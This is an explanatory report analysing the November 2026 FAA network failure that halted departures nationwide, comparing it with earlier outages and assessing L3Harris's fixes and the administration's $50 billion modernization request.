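Duffy told the same hearing that L3Harris had refused to turn over its logs. "I can't get the logs because they own it," he said. L3Harris replied that it had given the FAA full access to all of them, "which they reviewed at our headquarters beginning on Nov. 14," Reuters reported.

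Both statements could be partly true. The FAA could search copies of the logs with its own tools and give them to outside experts, which it could not do if it only read them at L3Harris's headquarters. FAA staff may also have seen records that never reached Duffy's office. But if the agency had full access, it is misleading to say that L3Harris "refused".

The two sides may be talking about different records. Reuters described the records as logs from the outage, while ABC News called them network test logs. Outage logs could show which site started the flood and when engineers noticed it. Test logs could show how L3Harris checked its equipment, or what happened when engineers tried to reproduce the failure.

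If Duffy cannot get copies of the logs because L3Harris owns them, the FAA shares the blame, since it could have negotiated a right to them when it bought the service. Not having the logs also weakens his charge of inadequate monitoring a little, because he has to base it on other evidence, such as what FAA staff saw at L3Harris, and he has not published any.

### The referral to the inspector general

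Later on December 2, Duffy asked the department's inspector general to investigate L3Harris. His memo listed three subjects, ABC News reported:

- testing before deployment, and what L3Harris disclosed about it
- the installation itself and its quality control
- network monitoring and the response to the incident

Duffy also asked for a review of the FAA's oversight of L3Harris, according to Reuters. He wants the inspector general to consider whether the company broke its contract, "misrepresented material facts, or submitted false claims." Under the federal False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false bill to the government can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The government has to show that the company knew its claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out or acted with reckless disregard for the truth, so careless work alone is not enough.

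Duffy's referral memo describes "potential" issues rather than findings, and they come from a preliminary internal investigation by a department that has its own conduct to defend. The inspector general works independently of the secretary and can confirm those suspicions, reject them or find fault with the FAA instead. L3Harris said it welcomed the investigation and intended to cooperate fully. If the company does not cooperate, the inspector general can subpoena its records, including the logs.

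## How does it compare with earlier ground stops and network failures?

The November 13 stop was the longest nationwide halt in departures since September 2001, though only one other had happened in between. The closest precedent was a failure in November 2009, when a misconfigured router disrupted the same network, run by the same contractor, during an earlier move to fiber. That failure did not lead to a nationwide stop, and controllers kept their radar and radio. Controllers lost radar, radio or both in later failures affecting Newark, Dallas and Minneapolis, but each of those was confined to one region.

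| Date | Scope | Duration | Flights affected | Cause | Did controllers lose radar or radio? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | All departures, and planes already flying | About two days | Nearly all | Terrorist attacks | No, though hijackers tampered with transponders |
| November 19, 2009 | 129 FAA facilities | 4 to 5 hours | 820 delayed | Misconfigured router in Los Angeles | No |
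| January 11, 2023 | All departures | 1 hour 52 minutes | About 1,300 canceled and 10,000 delayed | Deleted database files | No |
| April and May 2025 | Newark traffic | About 90 seconds at a time | Delays and cuts for weeks | Failed telecommunications lines | Yes, both |
| September 19, 2025 | Two Dallas airports | About 5 hours | Hundreds | Failed TDM lines and backups | At least some links |
| August 6, 2026 | Minneapolis en route center | About 2 hours | 87 departures delayed at the main airport | Not disclosed by the FAA as of August 9 | Yes, both |
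| November 13, 2026 | All departures; 17 of 22 en route centers unstable | 4 hours 21 minutes | 12,462 canceled, by the FAA's count | Flood of messages from remote sites | Yes, intermittently |

### The halts of 2001 and 2023

On September 11, 2001, the FAA's Command Center stopped all departures shortly before 9:30 a.m. Eastern time. About 20 minutes later it ordered the roughly 4,500 aircraft in the air to land. Ken Gray, a former pilot who teaches at the University of New Haven, said controllers "emptied the airspace out within two hours" (quoted in Parry, 2026, *FAA Ground Stop*). Airlines began flying again on September 13 under new security rules.

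The 2023 ground stop began after the computer system that distributes Notices to Air Missions (NOTAMs) failed on January 10. These notices tell pilots about hazards such as closed runways, and pilots must check them before they leave. A preliminary review by the FAA (2023) found that contract personnel had "unintentionally deleted files" while trying to resynchronize the main database and its backup. The agency found no evidence of a cyberattack.

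In a written statement, Billy Nolen, then the FAA's acting administrator, said the system seemed to be working again early on January 11 but still had formatting problems, so managers had the databases rebuilt. With that work unfinished and the morning rush approaching, Nolen consulted airlines and safety experts, ordered the stop at about 7:15 a.m. and lifted it at 9:07. By his times, the stop lasted about 110 minutes, though many news reports put it at about 90.

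The FAA had all night to see the 2023 stop coming. In 2026 it had 24 minutes.

Of the three nationwide halts, only the 2026 one began because controllers could not count on seeing and talking to aircraft. The planes most at risk were already flying, and a ground stop could only reduce the traffic around them. A missing notice, by contrast, mainly threatens planes that have not taken off, so holding planes on the ground dealt with most of that problem.

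The 2026 stop also disrupted airline schedules far more than the 2023 stop did. In 2023, the worst-hit airports had between 30 and 40 percent of their flights delayed, according to Fortune (2023), but airlines canceled only about 1,300 flights nationwide. The 2026 stop lasted a little over twice as long, and airlines canceled about seven times as many flights on the first day. The time of day probably accounts for much of the difference. The 2023 stop ended at 9:07 a.m., which left airlines the rest of the day to recover, while the 2026 stop ran into the evening.

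### Was it the longest since 2001?

The 2026 ground stop was the longest *nationwide* stop since 2001. Associated Press' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (2026) and ABC News' *Nationwide ground stop ordered at airports* (2026) both count it as the second since the September 11 attacks. The first, in 2023, was less than half as long. Parry called the 2026 order "unprecedented," which overlooks the 2001 and 2023 stops.

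Some reports leave out the word "nationwide," which makes the claim wrong. Funk called it the longest ground stop since the September 11 attacks, but the Dallas stop of September 2025 was longer, at about five hours. The 2009 network failure also lasted about five hours by the official count, slightly longer than the November 13 fault, but it did not lead to a nationwide stop.

About two hours into the 2026 stop, Gray predicted more broadly that Friday would be the most disruptive travel day since the attacks. Whether that was true depends on how one measures disruption. Southwest Airlines alone canceled nearly 17,000 flights in December 2022, more than the FAA's total for all airlines in November 2026. But Southwest's cancellations were spread over about ten days, while the 2026 stop caused most of its damage within a day.

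### The 2009 failure of the same network

The best account of the 2009 failure is a letter to Congress from the DOT Office of Inspector General (2010), the Transportation Department's internal watchdog. Harris (now L3Harris) was moving FTI's IP traffic from an older network to a new fiber one. While both networks were running, temporary routers at 26 core sites connected them. Each router had a "route map," a set of rules that kept traffic on the right paths and the two networks separate.

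The mistake dated from October 21, 2009, when Harris was moving the Salt Lake City en route center to the new network. An error in the temporary router at the Los Angeles center made the network act as if traffic could go either locally or through Salt Lake City. Nobody noticed the error because traffic went back to its proper routes when Harris restored the link between the two centers.

On November 19, an engineer took the link down again to put a new router into service in Los Angeles. The new router had the same error because its route map was copied from the old one. The engineer also forgot to add a command containing the word "no" before the link came back up. (On many routers, "no" at the start of a command cancels a setting.) When the link went live, the network began sending all its traffic through Los Angeles to Salt Lake City.

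The link was too small for that much data. The overload blocked about 75 percent of the routes on the fiber network and affected 129 facilities, when the work should have affected only 21.

By coincidence, October 21 was also the date of the first failed installation at El Dorado in 2026. In both years, the first sign of trouble, or the first chance to notice it, came weeks before the disruption. The El Dorado attempt failed openly, which gave L3Harris a better warning than the 2009 error, which had left no obvious symptom.

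### What controllers could still do in 2009

The 2009 failure cut off flight plans, weather data and the information the FAA uses to predict traffic nationwide. Controllers had to type in flight plans by hand, which slowed everything down. Their radar and radio kept working, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA accepts FTI outage review panel recommendations*. But the failure affected a separate system that sends FAA radar data to the Defense Department and Homeland Security.

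Controllers probably kept their radar and radio because those links ran separately from the IP traffic. In December 2009, IP carried only 1,808 of FTI's 20,982 services, or about 9 percent. The rest, including the voice and radar links that controllers needed most, used TDM circuits on the older network, so congestion on the new fiber could not easily affect them.

The inspector general's office warned that this protection might not last. Harris had removed the temporary routers by then, so the same sequence of events could not happen again. But FAA and Harris officials acknowledged that moving more services to the fiber network could cause more critical outages.

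### Why Harris took hours to find the fault

Harris had an alarm that was supposed to alert staff when any router's processor ran above 60 percent of capacity for 10 minutes. But a filter meant to silence repeated alarms from one router at an FAA technical center silenced the alarms from every router on the network.

Without the alarm, engineers followed several false leads. They first considered undoing recent changes at the Los Angeles center and the Command Center, which was then in Herndon, Virginia. They had trouble reaching a second Los Angeles router remotely, so they sent someone to reset it by hand, but it was not the problem. They spot-checked other core routers and found no general overload, but they had not checked Salt Lake City, where the overloaded routers were. Service began to return when technicians took one of those routers offline.

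Harris engineers looked at recent work in 2009, and the Los Angeles center was on their list, but they still took hours to understand the failure. A list of the day's work might therefore not have led L3Harris straight to El Dorado in 2026.

If L3Harris still used the repaired alarm in 2026, routers overwhelmed by connection attempts should have set it off about 10 minutes after the flood began, well before the FAA stopped departures. The alarm would have identified the overloaded routers, although not necessarily the sites flooding them. L3Harris has not said whether it still had such an alarm.

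Representative Jerry Costello, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee in 2009, asked why Harris took four hours to find "a seemingly small technical problem" and why it had affected the whole system. eWeek's *The Story Behind the FAA Flight-Plan System Crash* also quoted him asking whether the FAA's oversight of Harris was sufficient. Members of Congress asked similar questions in December 2026.

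### The first explanation in 2009 was wrong

Almost seven months after the 2009 failure, the inspector general found that a person had configured working equipment incorrectly. Earlier news reports had suggested that the equipment was broken. Associated Press' *Glitch snarls air traffic in latest woes for FAA* (2009), published on the day of the failure, blamed a small circuit board inside a router. Computerworld's *FAA glitch shines spotlight on troubled telco project* reported that a backup router had failed to take over.

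That is a reason to be cautious about the 2026 explanations, which are only weeks old, and to take configuration seriously as a possible cause.

### Did Bedford mean the 2009 failure?

Burke reported that Bedford told the House subcommittee about a similar outage on "Nov. 9, 2010," but this was almost certainly the failure of November 19, 2009. The two dates are easy to mix up, especially because the official reports on the failure came out in 2010. Burke paraphrased Bedford, so either man could have made the mistake. Funk and Hanson both reviewed the contractor's record and mentioned only the 2009 failure, although a second nationwide failure less than a year later would have been an even more obvious precedent.

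Bedford also compared the 2026 stop with the NOTAM failure. Contractors' work on a live system set off both, but the NOTAM system is a database and its failure did not come from FTI.

### Newark, Dallas and Minneapolis

On April 28, 2025, controllers in Philadelphia who handle traffic to and from Newark lost radio and, for about 90 seconds, radar. The FAA had moved this work from Long Island the previous year, but the radar data still went through equipment in New York and then over telecommunications lines to Philadelphia. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the primary line had failed and the backup had not taken over. The controllers' screens went dark again for about 90 seconds on May 9.

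A minute and a half without radar had effects for weeks. Several controllers took leave because of the stress, and the FAA limited flights at Newark. The agency also promised to replace copper connections with fiber, a reasonable response to failing lines, although the same kind of upgrade later set off the November 2026 failure.

The Dallas failure in September 2025 was also a problem with old circuits. The FAA blamed repeated faults in TDM service from the telephone company Frontier, as well as L3Harris's failed backups. TDM circuits usually fail one by one, but a regional approach facility may depend on several of them. In Dallas, a few simultaneous faults stopped departures from two large airports for hours.

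The inspector general's letter had described a similar weakness 15 years earlier. In 2009, an FAA study found several important sites where the primary and backup paths were not separate, or where nobody could prove they were. Harris said some had been separate until AT&T or Sprint upgraded its own network. A backup could therefore stop being independent without any change by the FAA or Harris.

The Minneapolis failure is harder to classify. *A Two-Hour Equipment Failure at One FAA Facility Grounded Flights* (de Vries, 2026) reports that the en route center there lost both radar and voice communications for about two hours on August 6, 2026. Delayed departures at Minneapolis–St. Paul waited about 90 minutes on average. One outlet blamed a double failure of the center's processing equipment, while others linked the outage to a wider telecommunications problem that also disrupted local internet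 and 911 service. The FAA had confirmed neither explanation when de Vries wrote, so the outage should not yet count as evidence about FTI.

The loss at that center was more complete than most of what controllers experienced in November, but the surrounding centers were still working. De Vries noted that a neighboring center cannot take on another's full workload at short notice, though it can help relay messages and keep new traffic out.

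Neighboring centers can take over much more of a failed center's traffic when they have more time. In September 2014, a contract employee set a fire that destroyed FTI equipment at the Chicago en route center (Hampton, 2015, *FAA’s Contingency Plans and Security Protocols Were Insufficient*). The surrounding centers handled much of its traffic during the more than two weeks it took to return to full service. The FAA couldn't do this on November 13 because most of the facilities that might have helped were affected by the same network failure.

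### What keeps recurring

Contractors working on live systems set off the failures of 2009, 2023 and November 2026. Contractors maintain FAA systems every day, so a failure during their work would not by itself show that the work caused it. But in 2009 and 2023 investigators found the specific mistake that caused the failure, and in 2026 the flood began shortly after the technician activated the device. There is no similar evidence for Newark, Dallas or Minneapolis.

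Backups failed in two ways. The backups at Newark and Dallas did not take over when needed, which regular testing might have revealed. The backups in November 2026 led into the same troubled network, a problem that testing each line separately would not have caught. The NOTAM failure began during work on the connection between a database and its backup, which shows that keeping a backup up to date can introduce errors.

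Old and new equipment were running side by side in 2009 and again in 2026. Chris Sununu of Airlines for America compared the current work to getting an iPhone to talk to a flip phone, Funk reported, and said he could not promise that November's failure would be the last. The overlap was easier to end in 2009, when Harris finished moving the IP services by December 13, less than a month after the failure, and then switched off the old network they had used. L3Harris cannot do that now because the fiber conversions are unfinished and much of the older equipment will stay in use until the FAA replaces it.

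Weak oversight also came up both times. The FAA had three representatives at Harris's facility in 2009 but did not know the company had misconfigured the network. In 2008, the inspector general's office had already recommended tighter control over changes to FTI equipment. After the 2009 failure, it advised the FAA to have enough experts of its own, use checklists and peer review for changes, and simulate how the network could fail. A separate panel appointed by the FAA administrator suggested building a working model of FTI on which engineers could test new settings.

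The FAA accepted the panel's recommendations in April 2010, but it is unclear how many it carried out or kept in place over the next 16 years. In December 2026, Duffy admitted that the department had struggled to find people with the right skills, which suggests that at least the advice about in-house experts had no lasting effect.

### What was new in 2026

The November 2026 failure was the first in the FAA's telecommunications network to make radar and radio unreliable across most of the country. The 2009 failure was also national, but radar and radio kept working. The failures at Newark and Minneapolis disabled both, each in a single area. Widespread radar and radio problems made a nationwide stop hard to avoid in 2026, because controllers can type in flight plans by hand but have no comparable substitute for radio contact with pilots.

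The 2026 failure also started at a site less important to the network. The 2009 failure started with a router in Los Angeles, at one of 26 core sites, where engineers would expect a mistake to have wide effects. El Dorado is one of thousands of small sites on FTI, so the FAA has many more sites to worry about than it did in 2009.

According to the inspector general's letter, the replacement fiber network was divided by en route airspace to help keep a problem within one center's territory. The divisions used the Border Gateway Protocol, a standard method for exchanging routes between separate networks. The flood of November 13 still reached 17 centers. L3Harris may have changed the design since 2010, or the messages may have traveled over older equipment that the divisions did not cover. If neither is true, the divisions were in place and did not stop the messages.

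## What has been fixed, and would more money prevent a repeat?

L3Harris and the FAA have dealt with the known trigger, but by early December they had not shown that they had fixed the weakness that let the failure spread. More money could eventually replace the old equipment that the flood overwhelmed, but it would do much less to prevent a repeat in the next year or two, when the risk depends mainly on how carefully L3Harris tests and installs new devices.

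### The measures so far

L3Harris and the FAA have announced five measures beyond blocking the El Dorado and Amarillo sites.

| Measure | Date | Status in early December | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching off the flooding function on more than 60 other Juniper devices | November 13 | Done | The known trigger |
| Pausing new Juniper installations | Announced November 17 | No announced end date | The known trigger |
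| Changing a router's software | L3Harris disclosed its request on November 30 | Requested | The trigger or the spread, depending on the router |
| Searching the network for other design flaws | FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford disclosed it on December 1 | Under way | The spread |
| Better monitoring | L3Harris promised it on November 30 | Partly under way, according to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy | How long a failure lasts |

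News reports differ on how much the FAA switched off. MPR News' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026) reported that the agency had turned off every Juniper router already installed. Silverman's *FAA router rollout paused as senators press for safety testing* (2026) reported that it had disabled only one function.

The narrower version is more likely. It matches Duffy's remark that the devices could no longer broadcast. Wings Magazine's *Congress skeptical as Trump officials seek $50B for air travel system* (2026) reports that the devices also translate between the old and new parts of the FAA's network. Turning them off completely could therefore have cut off the radios and radars that depend on them. Moon (2026), in *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*, put the number of other devices at 68, which would be every one in operation except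 El Dorado's.

In a letter dated November 16, thirteen Democratic senators asked the FAA to pause router installations. Ryan (2026) noted in *Senators Urge FAA to Pause Router Installations Following Ground Stop* that the FAA had not announced a pause as of the next morning. The agency confirmed one within hours, and the letter may have hastened the decision. Burke and Narcisi reported that Duffy called the pause "prudent" in light of the investigation.

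### What would stop the next flood from spreading?

Switching off the function and pausing installations both address the source of the flood, but neither makes the old routers better able to handle one. If another device began sending 250 connection attempts a second, those routers might fail the same way.

The software change could help with that if it is installed on the older routers, but the companies have not said whose equipment it is for. L3Harris called it "a more permanent solution," which suggests that the company considers its current measures temporary. Ryan (2026) noted in *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage* that the company gave no delivery date and did not describe the change.

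Bedford's testimony on December 1 left it unclear whether the FAA had fixed the design flaw. He told the House subcommittee that there was a flaw "that we need to mitigate" and that the FAA was working on it. Burke reported that he also said "We have mitigated that" and added that the agency was now looking for other flaws. Perhaps he meant that the FAA had blocked the one known route to a flood but had not yet corrected the design.

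Better monitoring would not prevent a flood, but it could help L3Harris end one before the FAA needed a nationwide stop.

A limit on connection attempts from each site would be a more direct remedy, but neither L3Harris nor the FAA has publicly mentioned one. L3Harris says it took "immediate measures" but has not described them, so they may include such a limit.

### Testing Duffy's assurance

Duffy told senators on December 2 that "this particular incident will not happen again," the Associated Press reported. That prediction is reasonable if read narrowly, because the function is off and L3Harris is not installing more of the devices.

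It still assumes that the function was necessary for the flood. The network recovered after L3Harris blocked two sites, but that does not show what the devices would have done with the function off. Engineers could find out by rebuilding the El Dorado installation in a laboratory, including the faulty fiber and the copper backup, and running it with the function on and then off. Neither L3Harris nor the FAA has published the results of such a test. Ryan reported that Senator Maria Cantwell asked Duffy why this installation had disrupted the whole network after 68 others had not. Without a good answer, it is hard to be sure that the function the FAA disabled was responsible.

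The function also has to stay off. In 2009, Harris copied a bad setting from an old router to a new one. L3Harris could make a similar mistake if it replaced a failed device and loaded an old configuration file. Regular automatic checks of every device's settings would guard against that.

The absence of another national failure since November 13 is almost no evidence that the fix works. The network's two known national failures came 17 years apart. At that rate, any three-week period has about a 99.7 percent chance of passing without one, even without a fix.

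Duffy's promise also covers only this incident. Harris made sure the exact sequence behind the 2009 failure could not recur, but the network failed again in another way.

### What the pause costs

The pause prevents a Juniper installation from setting off another flood, but it keeps the old equipment in service longer. MPR News reported that the FAA is relying for now on the old Cisco routers that the flood overwhelmed.

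L3Harris also calls the copper lines "increasingly unsupportable," so a long pause could lead to more failures like the one in Dallas in 2025. A regional failure does less damage than a nationwide one but is probably more likely in any given month.

How much the pause delays the fiber program depends on how many of the remaining sites need a Juniper device. Bedford counts 3,700 conversions done and 1,500 left, which makes that program about 71 percent complete. The router replacement has barely begun, with 69 of the planned 3,648 Juniper devices, or 2 percent, in operation. L3Harris has installed about 330 more that are not yet in use, and the FAA has not said what will happen to them.

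The senators set conditions for resuming: better operational testing, independent validation, proof that backups take over, and procedures for undoing an installation. A sample of the devices had passed tests by the FAA's technical center, but the senators doubted that the tests reflected real operating conditions.

Their conditions are sensible, and the FAA could meet them before November 13 is fully explained. It could resume installations at a few less critical sites, at night, with an engineer watching the traffic and ready to cut a site off. The greater danger is that the pause drags on because nobody wants to approve the next installation. On December 1, neither L3Harris nor the FAA would comment to Burke on the suspension.

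Burke said L3Harris's contract to upgrade the network was worth $1.7 billion and could reach $3.5 billion, but those figures match the 2002 contract and are probably out of date. Bedford has said the FAA spends $1 billion a year to maintain its old telephone network, although some of that may go to companies other than L3Harris.

### How the request reached $50 billion

Congress approved $12.5 billion in 2025 to modernize air traffic control. Most of it was still unspent in mid-November, but officials said they had allocated all of it and would finish the work by the end of 2028 (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Admin Officially Requests $50B for Air Traffic System*).

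The administration's requests for more money have varied widely. The department first asked for about $19 billion, but in April 2026 Duffy said he was seeking $10 billion for the next phase, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Airlines, Boeing push Congress for $20B to modernize air traffic control*. By September he wanted $30 billion. He raised the figure to $50 billion one day after the administration had submitted a smaller request, according to Livingston (2026), *Trump administration ups ante on aviation funds after ground stop*.

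The formal request, made in a letter of November 17, was for $50.1 billion in five nearly equal parts. *FAA details $50B request as lawmaker pushback grows* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes what the technology money would cover.

| Part of the request | Amount | Likely effect on a failure like November 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, including telecommunications, shared software and controller workstations | $10.1 billion | Direct, if it replaces the old routers and limits how far a fault can spread |
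| Grants for airport infrastructure | $10 billion | Little or none |
| Airport terminals | $10 billion | None |
| Five new en route centers to replace the current 22 | $10 billion | Uncertain |
| Up to 140 control towers | $10 billion | Little |

Telecommunications is one item in the first part, so less than a fifth of the request would go to the kind of system that failed. The increase since September is hard to justify by the ground stop alone, because even if all the technology money were new, it would make up only about half of the extra $20 billion.

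If all five new en route centers used the same software, one might take over another's airspace more easily than today's centers can. But each would handle a much larger area and depend on telecommunications lines to more distant radars and radios, so losing the links to one center would affect more flights.

### Is old equipment the root problem?

Duffy and Bedford have a strong case that the FAA must replace the network. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, judged more than 100 of the FAA's 138 air traffic control systems inadequate or unsustainable, according to the Washington Examiner's *FAA says air traffic control overhaul needs additional $20 billion*. The Straits Times reported that Bedford called the telecommunications network "patchwork" and "archaic" and said the FAA had to get off it as fast as it safely could.

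Their best argument is that as long as old and new equipment are both in service, they can interact in ways nobody has tested. If money shortens that period, it reduces the risk. Newer routers might also have handled 250 connection attempts a second without trouble.

However, a lack of money does not explain what happened at El Dorado. L3Harris already had the new device, the fiber line and a technician to install them. The work was part of the modernization that Duffy wants to speed up, and the old routers had worked until the new device flooded them.

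On November 15, the FAA distinguished that work from the upgrades Congress funded in 2025, noting that none of the upgraded towers had gone down. Two days later, administration officials listed replacing 70 percent of the copper lines among the projects under way with the 2025 money. L3Harris gives nearly the same percentage for its own conversions, so these are probably the same program. If so, the administration took credit for the conversions after describing the one that failed as separate from the 2025 upgrades.

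Spending faster could raise the risk for a while. Suppose each new device has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious disruption (an invented figure). Putting the remaining 3,579 into operation would cause three or four disruptions on average, whether the work took two years or ten. At the faster pace, the disruptions would come closer together, and engineers would have less time to learn from each one. Better testing and supervision would lower the chance that a device causes a disruption.

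Extra checks would be cheap compared with Duffy's request. If the FAA spent another $100,000 on checks at each of the 1,500 remaining conversions, the total would be $150 million, or 0.3 percent of that request. Finding engineers with the right skills may be harder than paying for the checks.

In September 2026, the GAO found that speeding up the modernization was necessary but added risks, including cost overruns, as Rosenberg (2026) reported in *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*. The GAO also found that the FAA had no reliable estimate of the program's lifetime cost and no integrated schedule for its first phase. Duffy disputed those findings on December 2 but promised to give lawmakers both documents that week.

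One of his priorities is a digital mesh network, Ryan reported. In a mesh, each site links to several others, so data can go around a broken line. That would help with failures like the one in Dallas, but the extra links can also give a flood of data more ways to spread. A new network would still need limits on what each site can send.

The old network also has to work until its replacement is ready. President Trump said in November that he had told Duffy to spend "as little as you can" on keeping the current system going. When Senator Tammy Duckworth asked about this, Duffy said Trump meant to avoid half-measures. But cutting maintenance would be a mistake, because even the work Congress has already funded will not be finished until 2028.

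### Where Congress stood in early December

Congress had not approved the request by December 2, and the full amount looked unlikely to pass. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, praised Duffy's use of the first $12.5 billion but said that renovating terminals was not a safety priority. Two other Republican senators also had objections. John Kennedy ruled out $50 billion but was willing to pay to replace copper with fiber. Rick Scott thought the necessary upgrades would cost about $10 billion and wanted airlines to pay for many of them.

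Duckworth, whose own estimate for modernizing air traffic control was $48 billion, objected less to the size of the request than to Duffy sending Congress a page-and-a-half letter instead of a plan. She warned him, "You cannot tear up the old system before the new one works."

On November 24, dozens of aviation groups urged Congress to provide at least $30 billion (Richardson, 2026, *Aviation groups urge Congress to fund FAA's $30 billion request*). Duffy had wanted that amount before the ground stop.

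Senate Majority Leader John Thune said in mid-November that he did not plan to use a party-line budget bill, which some Republicans hoped to pass before they lost power in January. He was seeking bipartisan support and expected the regular budget process to cover some of the less urgent items. Duffy would prefer the full amount at once but has said he is open to splitting the request and starting with the most critical safety needs. A smaller package for telecommunications and other safety equipment therefore seems most likely.
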